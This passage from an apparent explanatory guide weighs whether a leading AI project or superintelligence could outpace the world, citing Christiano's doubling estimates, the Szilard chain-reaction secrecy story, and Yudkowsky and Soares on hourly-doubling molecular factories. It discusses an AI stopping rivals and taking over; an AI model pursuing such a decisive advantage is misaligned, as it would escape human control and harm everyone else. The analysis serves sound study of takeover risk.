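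In the same guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that a small group could get so far ahead. New technologies usually spread, and a small group with a better method still does further research more slowly than everyone else combined. Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the world. That is a little over 13 doublings, which would require a lead of about 13 years if productivity doubled every year, or 13 months if it doubled every month. A team with $50 billion would need only a 200-fold increase, or fewer than eight doublings.

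The cases in earlier sections mostly support Christiano's view of how technology spreads, because rivals were often already working on the same problem when the leader succeeded. A leader that uses a new technology openly also shows them that it works. Cells have already shown scientists that molecular machines are possible, so this news might add little to that belief. But scientists would learn that existing tools are enough to make one and that a rival has done so, which are stronger reasons to spend money.

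Secrecy can delay followers only while they lack the same starting point. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret. Only one other person is known to have had the idea in the next five years. After news of fission spread in January 1939, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week. Szilard asked the others to keep quiet, but Joliot-Curie's team published in March and April. On 29 April *The New York Times* discussed fission explosions, and German officials held a secret meeting on fission the same day. Rival AI developers draw on mostly the same published science and train similar models, so an idea that one system finds may soon be within reach of the others.

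A leader could escape this pattern by stopping its rivals before they catch up. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not take over the world. Grace thinks a country might have managed it, but any small group inside the project would have struggled to. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage, partly because it would care less about risk and have fewer internal disagreements.

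Molecular machines could remove the need for huge plants, which held back the bomb programs. Yudkowsky and Soares think that tiny factories of the kind Drexler analysed could double in number every hour. At that rate, one gram of them would grow to a million tonnes in 40 hours if materials and energy did not run out first. They argue that a lead of a few months could then be enough. But this growth begins only when the first factory works, and the AI would have to build that one at the speed that ordinary laboratories, suppliers and instruments allow.
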